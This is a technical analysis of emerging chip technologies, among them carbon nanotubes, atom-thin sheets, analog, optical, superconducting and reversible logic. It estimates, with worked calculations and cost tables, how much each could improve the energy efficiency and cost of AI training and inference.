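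The chip draws 0.43 milliwatts and uses 0.43 microjoules per cycle. A 32-bit addition takes at least 32 cycles, so it uses about 14 microjoules, roughly 55,000 times as much as an instruction on an Arm core. This is partly because all the transistors are n-type, so the gates draw current even when nothing switches. The 2019 nanotube processor had more than twice as many transistors, both n-type and p-type, and ran ten times as fast.

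The yields reported in Semiconductor Today's *RISC processor based on 2D semiconductor FETs* (2025) show that the process is far from factory standard. Although 99.92% of individual transistors worked, only 7% of the 1,152-transistor registers did. If faults were independent, about 40% of the registers would have worked (0.9992¹¹⁵² ≈ 0.40), so there must have been other problems, such as faulty wiring or clustered faults. The researchers blamed their laboratory's cleanroom and tools.

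*A complementary two-dimensional material-based one instruction set computer* (2025) describes a Pennsylvania State University machine with both transistor types. It ran at up to 25,000 cycles per second.

*Chips in the Flatland* (Trakarnvanich, Sanchali and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test for when sheets have overtaken silicon. At a gate length below 10 nanometres, sheet transistors must match or beat silicon on at least three of five measures: current, subthreshold swing, the drain's influence on the channel, contact resistance and variation between devices. The result should hold for a meaningful sample, such as 100 transistors. As of May 2026 nobody had passed the test, and the June result doesn't pass because its channels are too long.

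### Why the industry prefers sheets to tubes

The preference for sheets isn't based on current, since nanotubes carry more in both simulations and measurements. In simulations by Afzalian (2025, *Ab-initio-NEGF Fundamental Roadmap for Carbon-Nanotube and Two-Dimensional-Material MOSFETs*), nanotubes carry more current than either silicon or sheets for gates down to 9 nanometres. *High-current p-type transistors from precursor-engineered synthetic monolayer WSe2* (2025) reports the record for sheets, 0.89 milliamperes per micrometre, which is about a quarter of what the best nanotube array carries.

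Bharadwaj and colleagues point out that the 2022 international industry roadmap lists both atom-thin sheets and carbon nanotubes, but imec's roadmap has sheets as the possible channel after silicon. Manufacturers have also put more visible work into sheets. Tom's Hardware's *Intel shows 300 mm fab compatible integration of 2D transistor contacts* reports that Intel and imec have developed contacts and gates for sheets that suit standard 300-millimetre production.

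The likely reason is that sheets avoid the worst problems with nanotubes. A sheet of molybdenum disulphide is always a semiconductor, so there are no metallic ones to remove. It covers the surface continuously, so nothing has to be lined up, and the manufacturer sets a transistor's width by etching, as with silicon. A stack of sheets also resembles the silicon nanosheets that factories already make. The larger band gap, typically 1 to 2 electronvolts, keeps leakage low. N-type and p-type sheets also now carry similar currents, which is not yet true of nanotubes in dense arrays.

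Sheets bring problems of their own. They stick weakly to the layers around them and can peel off during polishing. They also tear easily, and inserting foreign atoms in the usual way would damage them, so it is hard to make good contacts. Xi and colleagues found that this cancels the benefit of the short gate at the A2 node, the one after A3. Adding up the parts of one transistor gives the smallest possible pitch:

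10 (gate) + 2 × 5 (spacers) + 16 (contact) = 36 nanometres

Silicon needs 16 nanometres to grow a low-resistance contact. An atom-thin sheet also needs 16, because the metal requires a 10-nanometre trench and must overlap the sheet by 3 nanometres on each side.

Their simulated circuits were also too slow. The target for A2 is only to match the speed of the 2 nm node, and the basic design reached less than half that speed. Stray capacitance was the main cause, since the transistor's total capacitance was six times that of the channel. Wider channels and a better layout made the circuits much faster, but meeting the target would still require contacts about four times better than the best yet reported. Xi and colleagues conclude that sheets need a new transistor design rather than the one developed for silicon.

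On imec's roadmap, atom-thin sheets would arrive only after the A2 node, if at all. A3, the node before A2, is due around 2038, so sheets would probably arrive in the 2040s. *TSMC, ASML, and Imec target 2D chip mass production in Taiwan* (Chuang, 2026) reports a five-year target for mass production. Both dates could be right if the first products are less demanding, such as transistors in the wiring layers or on the back of a silicon chip. Factories can process sheets below 400 °C, so the sheets could do the same job as nanotubes in a stacked chip.

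Atom-thin sheets used as the main channel material would reduce the energy used by on-chip arithmetic, a saving that matters most in training and prefill. They would help decode mainly if used in the access transistors of memory stacked on the processor.

### Multiplying with currents

Analog in-memory computing removes most of the transistors needed for multiplication. The chip stores each weight as the conductance of a memory cell, which measures how easily current passes through the cell. The inputs are voltages. Current equals voltage times conductance, so the current through each cell is the product of an input and a weight. When several cells share a wire, their currents add.

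Take a list of two inputs, 0.2 and 0.1 volts, and a table of four weights stored as conductances of 1 to 4 microsiemens:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 (0.2 V) | 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 µA | 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 µA |
| Row 2 (0.1 V) | 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 µA | 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 µA |
| Current at the bottom | 0.8 µA | 0.6 µA |

The two totals are the product of the list and the table. An array with 256 rows and 256 columns does 65,536 multiplications this way in one step, without fetching any weights. Conductance can't be negative, so chips usually represent a weight as the difference between the conductances of two or more cells.

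In 2023, IBM reported one of the best measured results, from a chip that performs up to 12.4 trillion operations per second per watt. Its 35 million phase-change cells store weights in the structure of a glassy material. Five chips held the 45 million weights of a speech recognition model and came close to the accuracy of ordinary software, while a conventional computer did the steps between layers.

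That works out to 0.08 picojoules per operation. Nvidia's B200 uses about 0.44 at its rated 16-bit speed, but only about 0.11 with four-bit numbers, which are closer to what analog cells can store. The advantage over the B200 at four bits is only about 1.4-fold, although IBM used an older 14 nm process and would presumably do better on a newer one.

Noise limits the precision. If every cell's conductance is wrong by a random 5%, the sum over 256 rows is also wrong by around 5%, which corresponds to between four and five bits. The errors largely cancel in the sum, but so do the positive and negative products, so the total shrinks about as much as the error does. Conductances also drift with time and temperature. Developers can train a network with artificial noise so that it tolerates these errors, but they have to do it for each model.

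Analog memory can compute precisely by making repeated passes, though each pass takes more time and energy. In 2025 a group at Peking University used this method to solve small systems of equations to 24-bit precision, with each pass correcting the remaining error.

Converting the currents back into digital numbers also takes energy. Adding 256 products of two eight-bit numbers can give a 24-bit result, and each extra bit at least doubles the energy the converter uses, so designers keep only about eight bits. If such a conversion takes about 1 picojoule, a 256-row array spreads that over 512 operations, which adds very little to each. The two-row example spreads it over four, adding 0.25 picojoules to each, which is more than a digital chip needs for a whole four-bit operation. Analog arrays therefore have to be large, with all their rows in use, to compete with digital chips on energy.

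Mamaluy and colleagues favour a design that stores charge on a capacitor and uses two transistors per cell. They estimate that it would use 1 to 100 femtojoules per multiplication and addition, compared with 10 to 100 picojoules for today's accelerators, a gap of 100 to 10,000 times. But the estimate for the design covers only the devices, while the accelerator figure includes moving data around a whole system. A digital multiplier uses 0.1 to 5 picojoules, so the gain over it could be anything from nothing to several thousandfold. The transistors would also have to respond more linearly than those made for digital logic and leak very little, because leakage gradually changes the stored weight.

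Analog memory would help most with decode, because the weights stay in place. Like the resistive memory described earlier, it is less suited to attention and training, which keep changing the stored numbers. Capacity is also a problem. At four cells per weight, a 70-billion-weight model would fill about 8,000 of IBM's chips.

A chip that is fast at other tasks may not be fast at running language models. *Chinese team's brain-mimicking chip 'up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU'* (Chik, 2026) describes a 40 nm chip that stores data and computes in the same memory array. It reconstructs the folds of a brain's surface 50 to 478 times as fast as systems based on Nvidia's A100. That could be very useful to surgeons, but the chip is built for that kind of calculation and the A100 is from 2020.

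### Multiplying with light

In a simple optical processor, the brightness of a beam represents an input, and the fraction of light that a modulator lets through represents a weight. If a beam of brightness 0.8 meets a modulator that passes half of it, 0.4 comes out. A light detector then adds up several beams and turns the total into a current. Light crosses the chip in a fraction of a nanosecond, and beams of different colours can share a path.

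Lightmatter's *A New Kind of Computer* (2025) describes the most complete optical processor to date, which the company presented in *Nature* that April. The processor combines six chips in one package and performs 65.5 trillion operations per second on 78 watts of electricity and 1.6 watts of light. It ran an image classifier, the language model BERT and a program that plays Atari games, with accuracy close to that of 32-bit electronics. Unlike most analog hardware, it didn't require the models to be retrained first.

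The efficiency is less impressive:

79.6 watts ÷ 65.5 trillion operations per second ≈ 1.2 picojoules per operation

That is slightly better than the A100 of 2020 (about 1.3) but nearly three times the B200's 0.44. The package contains 50 billion transistors, almost as many as the A100, but does about a fifth as much arithmetic. Most of the transistors support the optics by storing numbers, converting them and keeping a million optical components in tune.

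The "16-bit" numbers also differ slightly from ordinary ones because groups of them share a scale, which lets the optics use their limited precision where it matters.

Precision is expensive for a basic physical reason. Light arrives as photons at random moments, so a pulse with N photons on average varies by about √N. To distinguish 2ᵇ levels of brightness, √N has to be at least 2ᵇ, and therefore

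photons needed ≈ 4ᵇ

Four bits of precision take 256 photons, eight bits 65,536 and twelve bits about 17 million. At the infrared wavelengths these chips use, the twelve-bit pulse carries about 2 picojoules. As with analog memory, that energy covers every multiplication in the sum, so longer sums use less energy per multiplication. The lasers, modulators and converters add much more energy.

Other groups project far better efficiency from simpler machines. In 2025, Microsoft researchers reported an analog optical computer. They expect it could reach 2 femtojoules per operation, but the prototype could handle only a few thousand weights.

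Optical processors would help most with prefill and large batches. Decode would still be memory-bound if the weights came from ordinary memory.

### Why Lightmatter now sells links

The company treats the processor as a preview of future technology. In the foreword to its announcement, it says that the problem today is connecting millions of chips, which its Passage products are meant to do.

Light is much easier to use for links than for computing, because a link's signal is only a 0 or a 1 and needs no precision. Copper is also a weaker alternative in links, because electrical signals lose strength with distance and the losses grow as the data rate rises. Fast copper links therefore reach only a couple of metres, while a glass fibre carries far more data for hundreds of metres with hardly any loss.

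Data centres already connect racks with optical fibre, but the conversion to light usually happens in a plug at the edge of the equipment. Newer products do the conversion next to the chip, which shortens the electrical part of the route. Nvidia says this cuts the power of a link carrying 1.6 trillion bits per second from 30 watts to 9, or from about 19 picojoules per bit to 6.

An optical link that saves 13 picojoules per bit is easier to justify than a multiplier that must use less than 0.44 picojoules per operation to be an improvement. Optical links would help wherever a model is split across many chips, both during training and when serving the largest models, but they wouldn't speed up a chip limited by its own memory.

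Lightmatter also argues that nanotube processors could at most double efficiency, because about half the energy of computation goes into charging wires. This is too pessimistic if nanotubes allow a lower voltage. A 20% lower voltage would cut the wiring energy by 36%, and the circuit would then be about three times as efficient if its transistors used no energy at all. But the energy used to charge wires still limits the gains from better transistors, including those made from atom-thin sheets.

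### Superconducting logic and its refrigerator

A superconductor carries current without resistance, but only when very cold. The switch in superconducting logic is the Josephson junction, two superconductors separated by a thin barrier. When the current through it exceeds a limit of around 0.1 milliamperes, the junction emits one short voltage pulse. A pulse stands for 1 and the absence of a pulse for 0.

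Every pulse has the same area, a constant of nature equal to 2.07 × 10⁻¹⁵ volt-seconds, so its energy is

0.0001 amperes × 2.07 × 10⁻¹⁵ volt-seconds ≈ 0.2 attojoules

A silicon transistor uses 30 to 50. The pulse lasts a few picoseconds, and superconducting wires carry it with almost no loss.

The usual metal, niobium, must be kept at about 4 degrees above absolute zero. Removing a watt of heat at that temperature takes about 70 watts of power at the thermodynamic minimum. Large helium plants, such as those at particle accelerators, need around 250 watts, and small laboratory coolers need several thousand.

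| Energy per switching event (attojoules) | On the chip | With a large plant | With a small cooler (5,000 W per watt) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary superconducting pulse | 0.2 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Yokohama's gradual switch | 0.0014 | 0.35 | 7 |
| Silicon transistor | 30–50 | none needed | none needed |

Even with an efficient plant, the ordinary pulse loses all its advantage over the silicon transistor. This comparison slightly favours silicon because it leaves out the 24 or so attojoules that silicon uses on wires for each transistor it switches, and the further 10 to 50% that data centres use for cooling and power conversion. Even with these included, the two technologies use roughly the same amount of energy.

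The second row is more promising. Researchers at Yokohama National University use a circuit in which an alternating current switches the junctions gradually instead of abruptly. In 2020 they presented a four-bit processor built from about 21,000 of these junctions. They estimated that its logic was about 80 times as energy-efficient as a 7 nm silicon transistor, even including the energy used for refrigeration. The complete processor ran at only 100,000 cycles per second in the test, although part of it worked at 2.5 billion.

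Size is the main obstacle. To hold one pulse as a circulating current, a loop needs an inductance of about 20 picohenries, and ordinary superconducting wire provides roughly 0.5 to 1 picohenry per micrometre. The loop is therefore tens of micrometres long and takes up an area where a modern silicon chip fits thousands of transistors. Newer materials such as niobium titanium nitride have more inductance per micrometre and could shrink the loops considerably.

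Memory has the same problem. Superconducting memories have held thousands of bits, while a DRAM chip holds billions. A large model's weights would have to be stored in conventional memory, which would either need cooling too or be connected by cables that let heat in.

The start-up Snowcap Compute plans to make AI chips with niobium titanium nitride. In 2025 it projected 25 times the performance per watt of the best existing chips, cooling included, and planned a first basic chip for the end of 2026. A technology like this would suit training and prefill in very large data centres, where one big refrigerator can serve many chips and the arithmetic units stay busy. High utilisation matters because the refrigerator runs even when the chips are idle.

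### Getting the switching energy back

Yokohama's gradual switching is close in spirit to reversible computing, which can also work with silicon at room temperature. An ordinary gate turns half of the energy CV² into heat while charging its output, because it applies the full supply voltage at once. If the supply voltage instead rises slowly over a time T, the loss falls to about

heat ≈ (RC ÷ T) × C × V²

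where R is the resistance of the transistors. With RC at 1 picosecond and a rise lasting 20 picoseconds, the loss is a twentieth of CV², a tenth of the usual half. Lowering the voltage just as slowly returns the stored energy to the supply.

The circuit can recover its energy only if it still has enough information to undo what it did. A NAND gate's output doesn't provide enough, because three pairs of inputs all give 1. Reversible designs use gates such as the Toffoli gate, which has three inputs and three outputs and flips the third bit only when the first two are both 1. Applying it twice restores the original bits. A longer calculation keeps its intermediate results, copies out the answer and then runs backwards to clear the intermediate results. That roughly doubles the number of steps and takes extra space.

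Working hardware for reversible computing is scarce. The Yokohama group built a reversible superconducting gate in 2014. In 2025, the start-up Vaire Computing reported that a silicon test chip had recovered part of its switching energy. The company planned an AI inference processor for 2027, and its long-term goal is a 4,000-fold improvement in efficiency.

The power supply may be the hardest part of reversible computing. It has to supply energy to the circuit and recover it billions of times a second, usually with a resonator that passes energy back and forth between the circuit and a coil. A coil small enough for a chip typically has a quality factor of about 20, so it loses 2π ÷ 20, or 31%, of the energy in every cycle. This limits the energy saving to about threefold, however efficient the logic is. Mechanical resonators lose much less, but engineers would have to combine them with the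 chip.

Leakage also limits the saving. By the formula above, a 4,000-fold saving needs a rise time of 8,000 × RC, or 8 nanoseconds. A transistor that leaks one nanoampere at 0.7 volts loses 5.6 attojoules in that time, over a thousand times the 0.004 attojoules that saving allows. Vaire would need a nearly perfect resonator and transistors that leak far less than those in today's fast processors.

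Neural networks are fairly well suited to reversible logic. Adding a weight times an input to a running total is easy to undo by subtracting the same product, and the chip has to keep the weights anyway. Some other steps, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, destroy information, but they are a small part of the work. Training and prefill would fit best, because they involve many independent multiplications that slow gates can do in parallel. Reaching the same speed would take a larger chip or more chips.

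## How much of each gain would reach machine-learning workloads

If a reversible chip did its arithmetic with 4,000 times less energy, the memory and network it needs would still use as much energy as before. Amdahl's law limits the other technologies in the same way.

### Where the time and energy go

Training and prefill consist mostly of large matrix multiplications. *Joule is FLOP* (Liu, Mo and colleagues, 2026) measured the energy used by one such multiplication on Nvidia's B200, with 8-bit numbers and matrices 8,192 numbers wide, and fitted a model to break that energy down by use. Moving data took 17.9% of the energy, but reading the external memory took only 3.8%.

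In *AMMA*, Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026) ran the attention step of decode for Alibaba's Qwen3-235B model on an H100 with a single request. The chip drew 693 watts, almost its full rating, while using only 5% of its arithmetic capacity.

| Share of the GPU's energy | Large matrix multiplication (B200) | Attention in decode (H100) |
|---|---|---|
| External memory | 4% | up to 29% |
| Moving data on the chip | 14% | 53%, including control circuits |
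| Arithmetic and background power | 82% | 18%, nearly all background power |

The 53% includes 130 watts for a large cache that hardly helped, because attention reads each stored value only once per token. Caches and control circuits are made of transistors, so better transistors could save energy in decode, though they wouldn't make it much faster.

*TokenJoule* (Karfakis, Yao and colleagues, 2026) lists the energy used by operations on the older A100. One 16-bit matrix operation uses 0.7 picojoules. Reading one byte from external memory uses 105 picojoules, about two thirds of which is used on the processor chip. At those rates, a model with 70 billion one-byte weights uses 7.3 joules to read its weights and 0.1 joules for arithmetic for each token it produces.

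GPUs use only about half of a data centre's power. Epoch AI estimates that at full load they use 41%, the rest of the servers 22%, other computing equipment 9%, and cooling and electrical losses 29%. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150-megawatt Meta site where the GPUs' share may be higher. If its 83,000 GPUs each draw 960 watts, the power limit that came out best in Meta's projections, they use 53% of the site's power.

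Training spends most of its time on arithmetic. Liu and colleagues reported that the arithmetic units were about 95% busy during large multiplications. *Efficient Fine-Grained GPU Performance Modeling for Distributed Deep Learning of LLM* (2025) found that two common kinds of traffic between chips took less than 5% of each training step on two academic clusters.

A chip slows its clock to stay within its power limit, so saving energy can also make training faster. A program by Liu and colleagues used 5.6% less energy than Nvidia's best program and ran 5.2% faster, although it took slightly more clock cycles. It used 0.38 joules for the multiplication, which would take 0.38 milliseconds at the B200's limit of 1,000 watts. That is 2.9 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, or 64% of the chip's rated speed.

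### Text generation for one user and for many

The B200 performs 4.5 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations per second and reads 8 trillion bytes per second from memory. To generate one token with a model of 70 billion one-byte weights, it needs 8.8 milliseconds to read the weights and 0.03 milliseconds for the arithmetic. According to NVIDIA, its newer Rubin GPU performs 17.5 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations per second and reads 19.2 trillion bytes per second from 288 GB of memory.

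| | B200 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the weights | 8.8 ms | 3.6 ms |
| Arithmetic for one token | 0.03 ms | 0.008 ms |
| Requests before arithmetic takes as long as reading | 280 | 460 |

Transistors ten times as fast would save a single Rubin user at most 0.007 milliseconds out of 3.6.

The last row ignores the stored context of each request. Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, gives the size of the key-value cache for each token of context as

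2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number

For LLaMA-3 70B with 16-bit caches, each token of context takes up 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes of cache. An extra request on a Rubin GPU adds 0.008 milliseconds of arithmetic, and reading its cache takes just as long once the context reaches about 470 tokens, roughly a page of text. With longer contexts, every extra request adds more reading time than arithmetic time, so adding requests never makes arithmetic the limit.

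As on the B200, memory would fill up before arithmetic became the bottleneck. With 4,000 tokens of context each, 166 requests fill the memory not used by the weights. Reading the full memory then takes 15 milliseconds per step, while the arithmetic takes about 1.3 milliseconds.

Measurements on smaller models agree with this. In *Mind the Memory Gap*, Recasens, Agullo and colleagues (2025) tested four models with 1.3 to 13 billion weights on an H100. Raising the number of simultaneous requests from one to 256 increased one model's tokens per second only 34-fold. During attention, the processor spent more than half of its cycles waiting for data.

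Faster arithmetic can still help when many users share a system. Karfakis and colleagues modelled 144 GPUs running DeepSeek-V3, which stores its context in a heavily compressed form. Each user had to get at least 15 tokens per second. Doubling the arithmetic speed reduced energy per token by 31%, compared with 26% for doubling the memory bandwidth. The faster arithmetic allowed larger batches while maintaining that minimum speed. When the batch size and other settings stayed the same, neither upgrade saved more than 6%.

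### When logic is only part of the energy

Suppose on-chip logic uses 30% of the energy and a new transistor cuts that tenfold. By Amdahl's law, the whole system becomes only 1.37 times as efficient:

1 ÷ (0.7 + 0.3 ÷ 10) ≈ 1.37

| Logic's share of the energy | Threefold cut | Tenfold cut | Logic uses no energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.07 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| 30% | 1.25 | 1.37 | 1.43 |
| 50% | 1.50 | 1.82 | 2.00 |
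| 80% | 2.14 | 3.57 | 5.00 |

Cooling and losses shrink roughly in line with the equipment's power, so an estimate of the real share can leave them out. GPUs use 57% of the remaining power, on Epoch AI's figures. In training, perhaps 90% of a GPU's energy goes into the processor itself, so logic and its wiring use about half of that remaining power. In decode, the 53% measured on the H100 gives a share of about 30%. Both shares are rough because they combine figures from different machines.

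If nanotube logic used a third of silicon's energy, a data centre would be about 1.5 times as efficient in training and about 1.25 times as efficient in decode. The accelerator alone would be about 2.5 times as efficient in training.

### The candidates compared

The fourth column of this table contains estimates. Unless marked "faster", they refer to the work a whole data centre does per unit of electricity.

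| Technology | Claimed gain | Part affected | Resulting gain (estimate) | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotube logic | A third of the energy, three times the speed | On-chip logic and wires | 1.5× in training, 1.25× in decode | Simulated processor cores |
| Nanotubes stacked with memory | 4× throughput | Reading memory | Decode 2.4–2.9× faster if the model fits | Measured on a small chip with old dimensions |
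| The same with more layers | Up to 12× | Reading memory | Decode 3.5–5× faster if the model fits | Simulation |
| Quantum processor | Quadratic or exponential speedup | Almost none of the work | 1.0× | Proofs, with no suitable machine |
| RISC-V | 1.27× for matrix instructions | Instruction overhead | At most 1.06× | Energy figures for 45 nm silicon |
| Atom-thin sheets | Shorter gates, no figure for a whole processor | On-chip logic and wires | Probably below 1.5× in training | Single transistors and simple circuits |
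| Analog memory | Weights stay in place | Reading and multiplying weights | Decode 1.3× faster with a full batch, 4–7× for one user | Measured chips with millions of weights |
| Optical arithmetic | About 40% less energy for attention | Attention in decode | At most 1.2× | Model based on component data |
| Optical switching | 8.4× less network power | Network | 1.08× | Model based on product data |
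| Superconducting logic | 25× the performance per watt | On-chip logic and wires | 1.9× in training, 1.4× in decode | Company projection |
| Reversible logic | 3× with ordinary coils, 4,000× as a goal | On-chip logic and wires | 1.5× in training, 2× at the very most | One test chip and a company goal |

The estimates for stacked memory depend on the share of decode time spent reading memory. Long, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Upright DRAM on Logic*, designed a processor with ordinary memory chips standing on edge on top of it. They project three times the bandwidth of memory placed beside the processor, but only 2.1 to 2.4 times the decode throughput. Amdahl's law gives the same throughput gain if reading takes 78 to 87% of decode time, and the table uses that range.

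Their design also shows that stacking doesn't require nanotubes. But the design needs much finer connections than engineers have demonstrated. With existing connections, it would have less than a third of the bandwidth of conventional memory. Yu and colleagues propose another silicon design, which replaces the GPU's processor chips with additional memory stacks with arithmetic units in their base. In simulations, it used 6.9 times less energy for attention than an H100.

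Stacked memory would do little to speed up training, which spends most of its time on arithmetic. The measured nanotube stack is also far too small to hold a large model, and if most of the weights had to stay in external memory, most of the gain in decode would be lost.

Analog memory helps most when a chip serves one user, because the weights then make up almost all of the memory traffic. With a full batch on the Rubin GPU, the weights are 70 of the 288 GB read at each step, so eliminating those reads makes decode only 1.3 times as fast. The single-user figure assumes that enough analog chips are connected to hold the model, which would take about 8,000 of the kind IBM built.

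The figure for optical arithmetic comes from *Rethinking KV Caching for LLM Decode* (2026), which proposes using light to recalculate keys and values instead of storing them. It estimates that attention would use 37 to 43% less energy than on GPUs. Converters and receiver amplifiers would use two thirds of the remaining energy. The estimate is for OPT-175B, a 2022 model with an unusually large cache. Newer models store much less, so they would benefit less. Lightmatter's optical processor, which has been built, uses more energy per operation than a B200.

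The optical switching row shows the opposite problem, a large gain that applies to only a small share of total power. *Opus* (2026) projects 8.4 times less power for the network, but the network uses only about 8% of the power at Meta's site.

If 5% of an AI company's computing went to problems that a quantum computer could solve instantly, using one would let the company get only 1.05 times as much done. Nobody has identified problems of that kind that take up close to 5% of such a company's computing.

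RISC-V's figure applies the earlier best case for an accelerator, a 1.12-fold gain, to a whole data centre.

These gains are relative to silicon of a similar generation. If silicon became 1.7 times as efficient before nanotube chips reached production and nanotubes didn't improve, nanotube logic's gain in training would fall from 1.5 to about 1.3. By comparison, Ardestani and colleagues report that Nvidia's GB200 delivers twice the performance per watt of the H100, from the previous generation.

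### Would models change to suit the hardware?

These estimates assume that models won't change, but researchers have often changed models to suit the available chips. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky and colleagues split their image-recognition network, AlexNet, between two gaming GPUs because each had only 3 GB of memory. The two halves exchanged data only at certain layers. The transformer, introduced in 2017, replaced language networks that processed words one after another. It processes all the words of a training text at once, which uses many more of a GPU's arithmetic units.

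Shorter, less precise number formats made Nvidia's chips about 32 times as fast, a larger gain than any other change produced. To use these formats, developers had to change how they trained networks. For example, they kept a more precise copy of the weights and rescaled values that would otherwise have rounded to zero.

Developers have also adapted models to cope with slow memory. Many language models now use grouped-query attention, in which several parts of the attention calculation share stored keys and values. Yu and colleagues calculate that this raises the amount of arithmetic done per byte 16- to 32-fold.

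It is reasonable to expect some adaptation of models to new hardware, but GPUs had advantages that most of the new candidates lack. Millions of people already owned GPUs for gaming when researchers started adapting neural networks to them. Low-precision formats were an extra feature on chips that could still run older programs, so developers could try them at little risk. If an optical or analog chip works well only with specially designed models, someone would have to train those expensive models for hardware that hardly anyone has.

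Changes to models that suit silicon can also make a rival less useful. Several groups have proposed memory chips with simple arithmetic units inside, and these chips worked well with older forms of attention. In Yu and colleagues' simulations, grouped-query attention cut the memory traffic of one such design 16-fold but made attention no faster, because the arithmetic units were too slow.

Redesigning models to suit the hardware would probably help analog chips most, since developers can already train networks to tolerate noise. Stacked chips would benefit from models that get more out of fewer weights, although such models would help conventional GPUs too. Nanotube logic and RISC-V don't need special models, because they do ordinary digital arithmetic. For quantum computers, researchers would have to find a useful model whose main calculation has a short input and gets far more than a quadratic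 speedup. There is no sign of one that could replace a language model.

### What new software costs

Even a model that doesn't change needs programs tuned for each kind of chip. Chen timed a 7-billion-weight model on Nvidia's L4, a small data-centre GPU, after reducing the weights from 16 bits to 4. The chip then had a quarter as many bytes of weights to read. The model ran 1.05 times as fast with one common software package and 1.4 times as fast with another. It ran 3.6 times as fast with a third, which had routines tuned for that generation of chip.

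Faster memory can be wasted in the same way. The H100 has 11 times the L4's bandwidth, but in Chen's basic setup it generated text only about four times as fast, partly because the host processor took too long to start each small step of the calculation. Recording the steps once and replaying them made the H100 26% faster, and the systems that companies use to serve models already do this. *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* (2026) found that an H200 without this technique was idle more than half the time when generating 1,000 tokens.

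Nvidia's own software leaves much less room for improvement. Liu and colleagues calculated the maximum speed possible within the B200's power limit, and Nvidia's best matrix routines reached 86% of it in their tests. Suppose a new accelerator is 2.5 times as efficient as a GPU on paper, but its software reaches only half as large a share of the possible speed. If the accelerator still draws full power, it is only 1.25 times as efficient as the GPU in practice.

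A GPU built from nanotube transistors could avoid this loss by keeping the instruction set of an existing GPU. Optical, analog and quantum processors can't avoid it, and a new RISC-V accelerator would face much of it because its matrix instructions would be new.

### The processor's share of the cost

Ardestani and colleagues write that accelerators and data centres cost Meta far more than electricity does, but they give no breakdown. The table below uses assumed prices to show how these costs might compare. It covers one 1,000-watt accelerator for five years, with a building that costs $10 million per megawatt and electricity at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour. The other two columns show the cost of the same amount of training with a nanotube accelerator that has the same purchase price.

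| | Silicon | Nanotubes, same speed | Nanotubes, same power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | $30,000 | $30,000 | $12,000 |
| Servers and network | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Building, with power and cooling equipment | $25,000 | $17,000 | $17,000 |
| Electricity | $7,500 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Total | $72,500 | $62,000 | $44,000 |

If the nanotube chip ran at the same speed as silicon but used less power, the cost of training would fall by a factor of about 1.2. That saving would disappear if the accelerator cost 35% more than a silicon one, which is quite possible for a new technology with low yields. If the chip instead used its full 1,000 watts to run 2.5 times as fast, and memory and links could keep up, one accelerator could replace two and a half silicon ones, and the cost of training would fall by a factor of about 1.6.

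The accelerator makes up about 41% of the total cost in the first column, so even a free one would reduce the cost of training by a factor of only 1.7. If RISC-V cut the accelerator's price by a third, which is speculative, it would save $10,000, about as much as nanotubes would save at the same speed. The accelerator's price also includes its memory, its packaging and the maker's profit, so making transistors more cheaply would reduce only part of it.

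Where electricity is scarce, cost is a poor measure of how much an efficient chip is worth. Ardestani and colleagues consider power a tighter limit on AI than the supply of accelerators. In their projections, Meta would get the most work from its site by running each GPU at 80% of its maximum power and installing more of them. A company in that position might pay considerably more for an efficient chip than its electricity bill alone would justify, because the chip would let it do more work with the same grid connection.
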